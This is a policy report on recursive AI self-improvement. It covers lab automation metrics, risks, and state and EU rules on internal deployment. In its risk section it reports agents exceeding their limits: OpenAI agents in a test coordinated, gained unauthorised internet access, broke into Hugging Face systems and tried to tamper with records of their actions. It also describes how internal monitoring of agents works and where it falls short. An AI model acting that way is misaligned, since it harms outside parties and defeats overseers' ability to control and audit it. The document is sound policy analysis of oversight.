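# Government instruments for managing recursive AI self-improvement, and their effects on domestic AI development

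## What recursive self-improvement is and how far it has gone

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems, with or without human help, build more capable AI systems, which in turn build better ones. The mathematician I. J. Good described something like it in the 1960s, and it remained speculative for decades. Governments began to address it in 2025 and 2026, when frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, began using those models to do a large part of their own research. The leading developers are American, as are most of the proposals for regulating them.

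AI companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in different senses. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and says the company has not reached that point. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has applied it to a process that can run "even while people remain involved", as quoted in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a study from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research. RSI has not happened in Anthropic's strict sense, but it has arguably begun in OpenAI's wider sense, which is more useful for policy because it covers present practice as well as a possible end state.

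### What AI systems now do in AI research

Building a frontier model takes engineering (writing code, running the machines, monitoring training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results). AI agents, models that can run programs and carry out long tasks on their own, now do a good deal of both.

AI systems have gone furthest in writing code. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, isolated the one that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the same job would take a person two to three days.

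Agents also run experiments towards goals that people set. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter was higher in August 2026 than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI's computing power also grew over that period, which may explain part of the rise.

AI models also contribute to AI development, less visibly, by producing training data. Chan, Winter and colleagues explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from which ones succeed. Models also filter the text used to train later models and supply part of the reward signal, the score that steers a model during training.

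An automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service.

People still choose most of the research directions, and very little of what OpenAI's agents write is high-level planning. The best evidence that this could change comes from an Anthropic project, published in April 2026, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing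 power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

Anthropic ran a second test on research judgement. It selected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models only the work up to that point, and had a separate Claude judge whose next step was better. Mythos Preview, the company's best model in April 2026, beat the human choice 64% of the time, against 51% for the best model of November 2025. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The models of spring 2026 were therefore useful for a second opinion but far from able to replace researchers.

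### Single improvements, better processes and closed loops

Much of this work is not recursive in itself. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The company warns against reading these multiples as real training gains, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code is. Engineers have always made improvements of this sort. If a developer used a faster script in its real training, its next run would cost less, but the gain could well end there.

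An improvement to the research process benefits every later project. For example, a model that is better at debugging speeds up work on its successor, and one that needs less computing power lets the company run more agents on the same chips. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. They concentrate on software because a company can use an improved model almost immediately, whereas improved chips take years of manufacturing and construction. If the loop compressed years of AI progress into months or less, researchers would call it an intelligence explosion. Estimates vary widely on how much research has sped up so far and how much further it could.

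As long as people do part of the work, they limit its pace. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If a project takes 100 working days and AI does nine tenths of it ten times faster, that share falls from 90 days to 9. People still need 10 days for the rest, so the project takes 19 days, about five times faster. If AI were a thousand times faster, the project would still take just over 10 days. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review of code became the bottleneck once agents wrote most of it.

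A closed loop has no human step to limit it, although computing power and the length of training runs still would. Pistillo and colleagues conclude from the same arithmetic that companies give up more by keeping people involved as automation proceeds, because each human step removed yields a larger gain than the one before. This loss grows most for a company with close competitors.

### The automation scale

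Measuring how far a developer has moved from no automation towards a closed loop requires a scale. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, divided AI research into more than sixty tasks, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Anthropic reports its own position on this scale, which runs from AL0 to AL5 (AL stands for automation level).

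An example task is testing whether a new way of filtering training text makes a model better at mathematics. At AL0, a researcher does all of it without AI. AL1 and AL2 cover lighter assistance, from explaining an error message to drafting part of the filter, which the researcher then corrects and runs. At AL3, the AI "collaborates". An agent writes the filter, starts the training run and plots the results, while the researcher closely directs each piece and fits the pieces together. At AL4, the AI "leads". The researcher asks whether the filter helps, and the agent carries out the task while the researcher supervises, corrects its course and approves the outcome. At AL5, without being asked, the system identifies the model's weakness in mathematics, proposes the filter, tests it and builds it into the next model's training.

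The step from AL4 to AL5 matters most for RSI, because it removes the person who sets the question and accepts the answer.

### What the developers report

Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to company figures in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was rated AL3 or above, and none was rated AL5. Anthropic based the ratings on internal work records, including Slack messages. The share of Anthropic's code written by AI rose from low single digits before February 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and Pistillo and colleagues put it at over 90% for November.

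OpenAI publishes a different measure, the ratio of its agents' running time to its research staff's working time. Before June 2026, the staff's working time was still greater. By mid-August, the research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, and Pistillo and colleagues report that the figure was 5.7 by November.

| Developer | Measure | Earlier value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
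| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" (AL4) | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Anthropic | Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 90% (November 2026) |
| OpenAI | Agent workdays per human workday | Under 1 (before June 2026) | 5.7 (November 2026) |

All of these figures come from the companies themselves, and nobody can convert one into another. Anthropic's 26% is a share of work, its code figure is a share of lines, and OpenAI's ratio is agent hours divided by human hours. OpenAI's ratio is the easiest to misread because it rises when an agent takes longer to reach the same result. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that 3.1 agent workdays equal 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, summed over agents running in parallel. OpenAI also reports that, over the preceding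 six months, more than half of its agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Pistillo and colleagues take the 26% to mean that high-level decisions, including safety assessments and decisions to deploy a model, are increasingly passing to agents. That goes further than the definition of AL4 allows, since a person still makes the request and approves the output, and they acknowledge that people keep control of the consequential go-or-stop decisions. They argue more convincingly that a company-wide average can hide a single line of research in which agents lead every task. The loop could be nearly closed there while the company-wide share still looked moderate.

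Outside checks have not yet supplied the missing evidence. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, assessed Anthropic's research acceleration in the autumn of 2026, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, redactions cover most of the decisive evidence. Three separate measures at two companies all rose steeply within months, so the direction of change is hard to doubt, but the exact levels are less certain.

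### Benefits and risks

Developers pursue automated research partly because it could bring AI's benefits forward by years or decades. Chan and colleagues mention medical cures and new manufacturing technologies. OpenAI expects cheaper AI for everyone, and argues that an automated researcher could also work on safety and on defences against dangerous AI agents. Some benefits have already arrived. Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities within weeks of its first use in a programme to secure important software. Other benefits would come more slowly, however fast AI research moved. Anthropic concedes, for example, that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

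The policy debate is mainly about three risks, which Chan and colleagues describe in a paper whose co-authors include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic.

One risk is that AI capabilities could grow faster than society can adapt. In a digital field such as cybersecurity, defenders can use the same AI as attackers and may keep pace. Keeping pace would probably be harder in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people one at a time.

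Another risk is the loss of human oversight. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and eventually lose the expertise to fix them. A misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could then pass its defects on to the successors it helps build. Human oversight is already limited. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automated monitor screens each action before it takes effect, and a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people see about 50.

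Events in 2026 made this risk concrete. In July, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were working through cybersecurity tests, supposedly isolated from one another. They coordinated, gained unauthorised internet access, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. OpenAI responded by pausing one kind of training for two weeks for the latest models it meant to release. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had failed to disclose it. Pistillo and colleagues count incidents at all the leading developers, and every incident began in internal deployment, where models work inside the company that made them. In one OpenAI case, the monitoring system flagged a problem within 15 minutes and a person began to look three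 minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

The conduct of the Hugging Face agents is evidence that developers struggle to contain the agents they run, and it weakens the assumption that a model poses little danger to outsiders until its release. It leaves open whether a misaligned system would corrupt the next model, because the agents were taking a test rather than building a successor.

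The third risk is concentration of power. Courts, legislatures, rival companies and rival states restrain one another only while none can think and act far more effectively than the rest. A government or company with sole access to a much more capable system could escape those restraints, and a state that expected a rival to do so might threaten or take pre-emptive action. This risk is the most speculative of the three because it requires a large and lasting lead, which the spread of AI capabilities to other actors could prevent. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that AI might become superhuman in a few fields long before it does so in general, which would leave more time to respond to all three risks.

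There are five positions on what governments should do. The first, preparation, would leave developers unrestricted and put public effort into defences, expertise and emergency plans. Mandatory reporting would require developers to tell the government how far they have automated their research and what has gone wrong. Independent evaluation would have an outside assessor examine a powerful model before its developer uses it internally. A speed limit would slow the step from one model generation to the next without forbidding it. Prohibition would bar developers from using AI systems to build more capable successors.

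## What existing rules require of AI used inside laboratories

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all enacted rules for frontier developers. The United States has no federal statute of this kind, only a voluntary White House accord with leading companies. The three state laws share most of their wording, and *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes them as apparently coordinated. Each has a few provisions that cover internal deployment, but most of the detailed duties begin when a company releases a model. By then, the company may have been using the model for research for months.

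### California

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, came first. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, and the definition applies even if the model is never released to the public. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

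The law deals with catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades the control of its developer or user.

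A large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and reduces these risks. Two of the ten required topics concern internal use directly. The developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". It must also describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the developer's oversight. The developer sets its own thresholds and safeguards, but the state can penalise it for ignoring them.

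Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It may set another reasonable schedule if it gives the office that schedule in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the developer's risk assessments and the role outside evaluators played in them. Because the law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, a model used only inside the company does not need a report.

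Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the narrow definition of such an incident, a loss of control or the theft of model weights (a model's trained parameters) counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model's deception of its developer if it subverts the company's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk.

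The July break-in at Hugging Face, for example, caused no reported injuries, so it could probably qualify under SB 53 only as deception, based on the agents' attempt to tamper with their records. The law makes an exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception, but that exception probably doesn't cover a cybersecurity test. OpenAI would still have had to judge for itself whether catastrophic risk had materially increased.

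Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from a large developer. This limit could matter a good deal for automated research, because a well-funded laboratory that worked only on building a self-improving system and sold almost nothing could train models above the computing threshold while its revenue stayed under $500 million. It would have to report incidents and respect whistleblowers' rights. But it would not have to give the state a framework or summaries of internal risk, and it would face no civil penalty under SB 53 for failing to report an incident.

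Officials may learn of a problem inside a laboratory only if an employee tells them. SB 53 therefore bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

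These protections cover only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs research agents and notices something alarming might not qualify. That engineer could still report a violation of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law, but reporting a danger that broke no rule would be riskier.

California added two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate auditors rather than developers. SB 813 creates an official status for independent verification organisations, private bodies that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risk. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a verifier may take payment from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result. Developers do not have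 to hire a verifier, but they might want an audit as protection against lawsuits, because a court may treat it as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence when someone claims that an AI system caused harm.

AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, which the same agency must open by 1 January 2029. From that date, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may offer or conduct the audits the law covers. They may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, and they must turn down work where a financial or personal interest would impair their independence.

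Neither law changes what a developer must do about a model it uses internally, but they could help create a profession that Illinois will soon need.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows California's law. It has the same computing-power and revenue thresholds, the same framework and the same two provisions on internal use.

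New York is stricter on several points. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of establishing that it happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. A large developer needs the agreement of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to report on internal risk less often than every three months, whereas in California it can set its own schedule. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

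New York also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. Because this rule covers development, it applies before release. The statement must identify the company, its main owners and its contacts, but it need not list the company's models. The Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A developer that trained and used a research model entirely in another state could argue that New York's rules did not yet apply to that model.

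Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law on 6 July 2026. Its main addition is that large frontier developers, again those with more than $500 million in revenue, must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The disclosure and whistleblower duties apply from 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit duty begins a year before California's registry of auditors has to open.

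The framework must address risks from internal use. Large developers must also regularly send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state's emergency management agency, and report incidents to that agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, says the penalties match New York's.

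An auditor in Illinois will check whether a company has complied with the Act, which is a narrower task than judging whether a model is safe to use. A company with a lenient framework could therefore pass. But an outside auditor with access to internal records could discover that a company had skipped a review it promised, or that its summaries left out an unwelcome result. California and New York have no equivalent check.

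The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a de facto national standard because developers run the same models across the country. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

### The European Union, Britain and China

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the state laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties.

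On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million, whereas California can seek up to $1 million for a single violation.

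It is unsettled whether any of this applies to a model that a company keeps for its own use. The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the market, which would seem to exclude internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies a way internal deployment may still be covered. The Act treats an AI system as "put into service" when a provider supplies it for its own use. A recital, one of the explanatory notes before the Act's articles, adds that a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into such a system. Research agents need tools and connections to the company's computers, so most models used for internal work would qualify.

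A developer could reply that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The same recital makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, but it states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A separate exemption covers systems that exist solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper doubt that it protects a company using AI to speed up commercial model development. They seem right, since the result is a product for sale.

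Their reading is reasonable, but much of it rests on a recital, which guides interpretation but doesn't itself create duties. In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Pistillo presents the arguments on both sides and calls the question open.

The code of practice only partly covers AI used inside laboratories. Its signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. But they must give the Commission a detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results only when they place it on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that, for a model used only internally, the Commission would mainly see a high-level description of the company's procedures.

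Britain has no statute governing frontier AI developers, and its AI Security Institute tests their models by agreement. China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so the rules do not cover a Chinese laboratory's internal research models.

| Rule | Who must comply | Duties that reach internal use | Incident reports | Highest penalty | Timing |
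|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Framework covers internal risk; summaries every three months | 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models at least partly in New York | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | From January 2027 |
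| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers for most duties | Framework and regular summaries, plus an annual outside audit | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | From January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models; strictest duties for systemic risk | Unsettled under the Act; the code covers a model's whole life | Serious incidents, before or after release | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
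| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | None for developers | None | Loss of official status or registration | Criteria by January 2028; registry by January 2029 |

### The internal-deployment gap

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, uses it for eight months to design a successor, and releases only the successor, in September. SB 53 would require the company to review its own risk assessment when it decided to use the first model extensively, and to send the state roughly two confidential summaries. The company would not have to publish a transparency report on the first model or let any outsider examine that model. Its first transparency report would describe the successor and would appear after the research was over.

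*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI used their most capable models, Mythos and GPT-6 Astra, internally before releasing them. It argues that requirements beginning at public deployment therefore do not address the risks of automated AI research.

That argument is only partly true of the state laws, which impose some duties on internal use. Kwon and Casper, who wrote before Illinois acted, explain why those duties may achieve little.

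Neither California nor New York defines "extensively". The roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's internal platform would surely count as extensive use. It is less clear whether a small team would qualify if it let agents using a new model run a single line of research almost alone. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to key definitions every year, but the statute lists only those that determine which models and developers the law covers, so "extensively" is not included.

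Internal models also change between reports. Companies release models in versions because customers need predictable behavior, but they can retrain an internal model or give it new tools on any day. Kwon and Casper describe a system that passes an assessment in January and then changes daily throughout February. By March its capabilities may be quite different, yet the company may not have had to disclose anything new, because each change was too small to meet its own definition of a substantial modification. The EU's code has a similar weakness, because it calls for reassessment after material changes to a model but largely lets the provider judge which changes are material.

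Even quarterly reporting is slow at the present pace. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude "leads" jumped to 26% in only two reporting periods, and neither the California nor the New York statute would have required the company to report the jump.

Officials also get almost all their information about an internal model from the company, whereas users, researchers and competitors can all examine a released model and report problems. California and New York receive summaries of risk assessments, not the underlying test results, and Kwon and Casper find that neither law provides a way to check the summaries' accuracy. Illinois's auditors should reduce this problem starting in 2028.

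The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in Congress, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But the department would first have to know that the developer had a model worth examining. The bill would enforce these demands by barring companies that do not comply from releasing their models, which would not deter a company that used its best model only internally.

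Chan and colleagues make a different criticism, that current reporting rules either cover internal AI research inadequately or fail to specify what companies should measure. For the state laws, the second fault is more serious. Even if a court or regulator defined "extensively", the duty to report would still concern catastrophic risk as the company assesses it. A developer could meet every deadline and answer truthfully without telling the state that it had moved from AL3, where AI collaborates, to AL5, where AI works alone, unless its own framework treated that change as a catastrophic risk.

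Lawmakers had a practical reason to build their rules around release, which happens on a known date and is hard to hide. Internal use often has no such date, because a company can gradually expand a model's role from a few trial experiments to running most of a research programme. A law aimed at automated research would need another trigger, such as a measured level of automation or a capability test result.

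## The case for preparing without restricting developers

Nobody yet knows what level of automation or which test result should trigger limits on automated research. Governments could hold off on binding limits unless they prove necessary, and meanwhile learn enough to set them well.

The case for this position rests mostly on uncertainty about what automated AI research will produce. The policy analyst Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, describes two extremes among the plausible outcomes. In the first, automated research would bring noticeably better models every one or two months instead of every three or four. In the second, it would produce AI well beyond human intelligence within a few months to a couple of years. A rule strict enough for the second outcome could burden developers needlessly in the first, whereas better information and greater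 expertise among officials would be useful in both.

### Who would wait, and why

President Trump's administration has relied mainly on the companies. Trump described his approach as corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson, who joined him and industry executives at the September meeting that produced a voluntary accord, has pointed to the commitments the companies made there.

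The administration has not ruled out legal duties. Jay Clayton heads the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump created in October to coordinate AI policy. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says the task force is considering mandatory incident reporting because of incidents like one in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. Its recommendations are due around 1 February 2027.

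Ball also accepts leaving the details to the companies for now, but mainly because he doubts that officials could design safety or security standards that improved on what developers already do. He thinks an attempt would probably make things worse. Advanced AI may also soon change which standards are feasible. He does want someone to check that developers follow their own published plans, much as private firms audit a company's accounts under public oversight. He puts the average audit fee at under 0.1% of revenue, a figure he took largely from an AI model's analysis of company filings.

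Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, dispute the idea that making AI safer must slow it down. They argue that some measures reduce risk at almost no cost to innovation, and that governments should adopt these at once. Their case rests on four assumptions:

- AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution could arrive within ten years.
- Its capabilities, benefits and risks are deeply uncertain.
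- A technology with such military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
- Building the institutions to provide that oversight takes years.

The last two assumptions count against leaving everything to the market, and the second counts against writing detailed rules early. Winter and Bullock support the case against early rules with examples of lawmakers guessing wrong. Congress regulated home taping in 1992, and the personal computer soon made the law mostly obsolete. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model after apparently spending under $6 million on the final training run of its base model. The final run is only part of a model's cost, so the comparison somewhat overstates their case, but the threshold would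 still have become outdated quickly.

The "radical" part of their proposal is that governments should spend almost without limit on preparation, because so much is at stake that even a 95% chance of wasting the money would be acceptable. Winter and Bullock argue that the same reasoning doesn't justify slowing AI down for a small chance of preventing a catastrophe. Powerful AI could itself prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic, so they think slowing it down could do just as much harm.

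They also want to go well beyond voluntary measures, with federal laws that would make developers publish some safety information and report more sensitive matters to the government in confidence. The laws would also protect whistleblowers and, later, require outside audits. By their estimate, a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. That estimate excludes the work of preparing the contents, though developers already do much of it. None of these duties would limit what a company may build.

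### Voluntary testing and the White House accord

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days (Mondaq, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, 2026). A classified benchmark determines which models qualify. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or pre-clearance (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). In a June letter to the administration, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana also called for voluntary federal testing but proposed no specific regulations or thresholds (LeoDex, *Senator Banks urges Trump administration to evaluate autonomous AI systems*, 2026).

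The order's testing is poorly suited to automated AI research. The benchmark measures skill in cyber operations, not AI research, and the government gets access shortly before release, when the company may already have used the model internally for months. While the administration was still considering the order, Hatheway (2026) argued more broadly in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that reviewing a model without consequences is not meaningful oversight. Supporters of preparation could answer that officials still learn from a test even if they cannot act on the result.

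The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document dated 29 September 2026, covers more of what happens inside a laboratory. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, agreed to monitor their models during training as well as deployment, and to prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to computer systems. An internal team and an external auditor would each check that these controls worked, and an independent board committee would review compliance.

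Administration officials and the companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then.

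Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but they have no legal force, so a company that missed a deadline would risk only embarrassment or political pressure. They also focus on dangerous capabilities and unintended access rather than on how much of its research a company hands over to AI. A company could keep every commitment while moving from AL4, where people still approve the work, to AL5, where they do not.

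The administration may give companies less freedom in practice than its documents suggest. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. *Who is Arvind Raman?* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department imposed temporary export restrictions that affected Anthropic in June, after a dispute over the company's models that involved the Pentagon. A developer that feared similar treatment might not feel free to refuse a voluntary test.

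### CAISI's role and resources

Most of these plans depend on a small centre in the Commerce Department that tests frontier models before release. Its tests include checking whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with the centre since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined later, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

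The Biden administration established the AI Safety Institute. In 2025, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as part of a turn away from "safety", according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. By 12 October 2026, it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) calls it. The second change probably follows from an executive order of 29 September that directs officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Most proposals still call it CAISI.

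The centre is poorly equipped for the work these plans would give it. It lost two directors in 2026. The administration reportedly asked the first, Collin Burns, to resign after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, and his successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its staff were answering to the White House. Winter and Bullock estimate that Britain gives its own institute roughly ten times as much money. The case for waiting assumes that the government will prepare in the meantime, but the United States has so far done little to prepare.

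### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced a bill in late August 2026 that would give CAISI better information about automated research. They were responding to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

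CAISI would track how capable AI systems are becoming at doing AI research on their own. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) formally gives this task to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI.

The bill would also set terms for the agreements under which developers submit models for testing before release. If CAISI asked, a developer would have to disclose how far it had used AI to build the model. CAISI could request any measure of this that the company already kept, an estimate of how much AI had been used without human review, and the method behind that estimate. CAISI would also have to test the model's ability to carry out AI research autonomously.

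Companies already keep measures like Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's count of agent workdays, so disclosing them would take little effort. Officials would probably learn more from the estimate of unreviewed work, because it bears directly on whether people still supervise the research.

Participation would stay voluntary for developers under the bill. The director could not sign a testing agreement without these terms, but a company that signed no agreement would have no obligations to the government. Rep. Pat Harrigan's office emphasises that the bill creates no new regulatory mandates.

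This design could give a company that does not want to disclose its use of AI a reason to refuse testing altogether. If it refused, CAISI would learn less than it does now. Under the bill, the director "may not enter into" agreements without the new terms, so the terms might not affect the agreements that the five developers have already signed. Because the bill concerns testing before deployment, a company could also keep a model for internal research without ever submitting it.

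### The Institute for Progress plan

The Institute for Progress, a Washington research organisation, has published the most detailed plan for preparation, also in response to *Pacing the Frontier*. It finds good evidence that companies are moving quickly towards full automation, but much less evidence about how much this would accelerate AI or what harm it would do. It does not think automation currently justifies a slowdown.

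The institute sets five criteria for any measure adopted now. A measure should target only development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and it should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should be cheap, or clearly beneficial, even if automated research turns out to be harmless. It should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries, or create a regulatory apparatus likely to be misused. The plan's 23 measures fall into seven areas.

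| Area | Number of measures | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Voluntary data on automated research; legal duties to disclose risk management and incidents |
| State capacity | 3 | Money and staff for CAISI; clearer roles for agencies; intelligence on foreign AI |
| Risk management | 1 | CAISI guidelines for a rapid rise in capabilities |
| Verification | 6 | A public-private consortium, test hardware, prizes, a verifiable data centre, research programmes and monitoring of foreign computing power |
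| Resilience | 2 | Stronger cybersecurity and biosecurity |
| The US lead | 7 | Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, protection against copying and theft of models, more electricity and data centres |
| International cooperation | 2 | Guidelines developed with China; joint work by national AI institutes |

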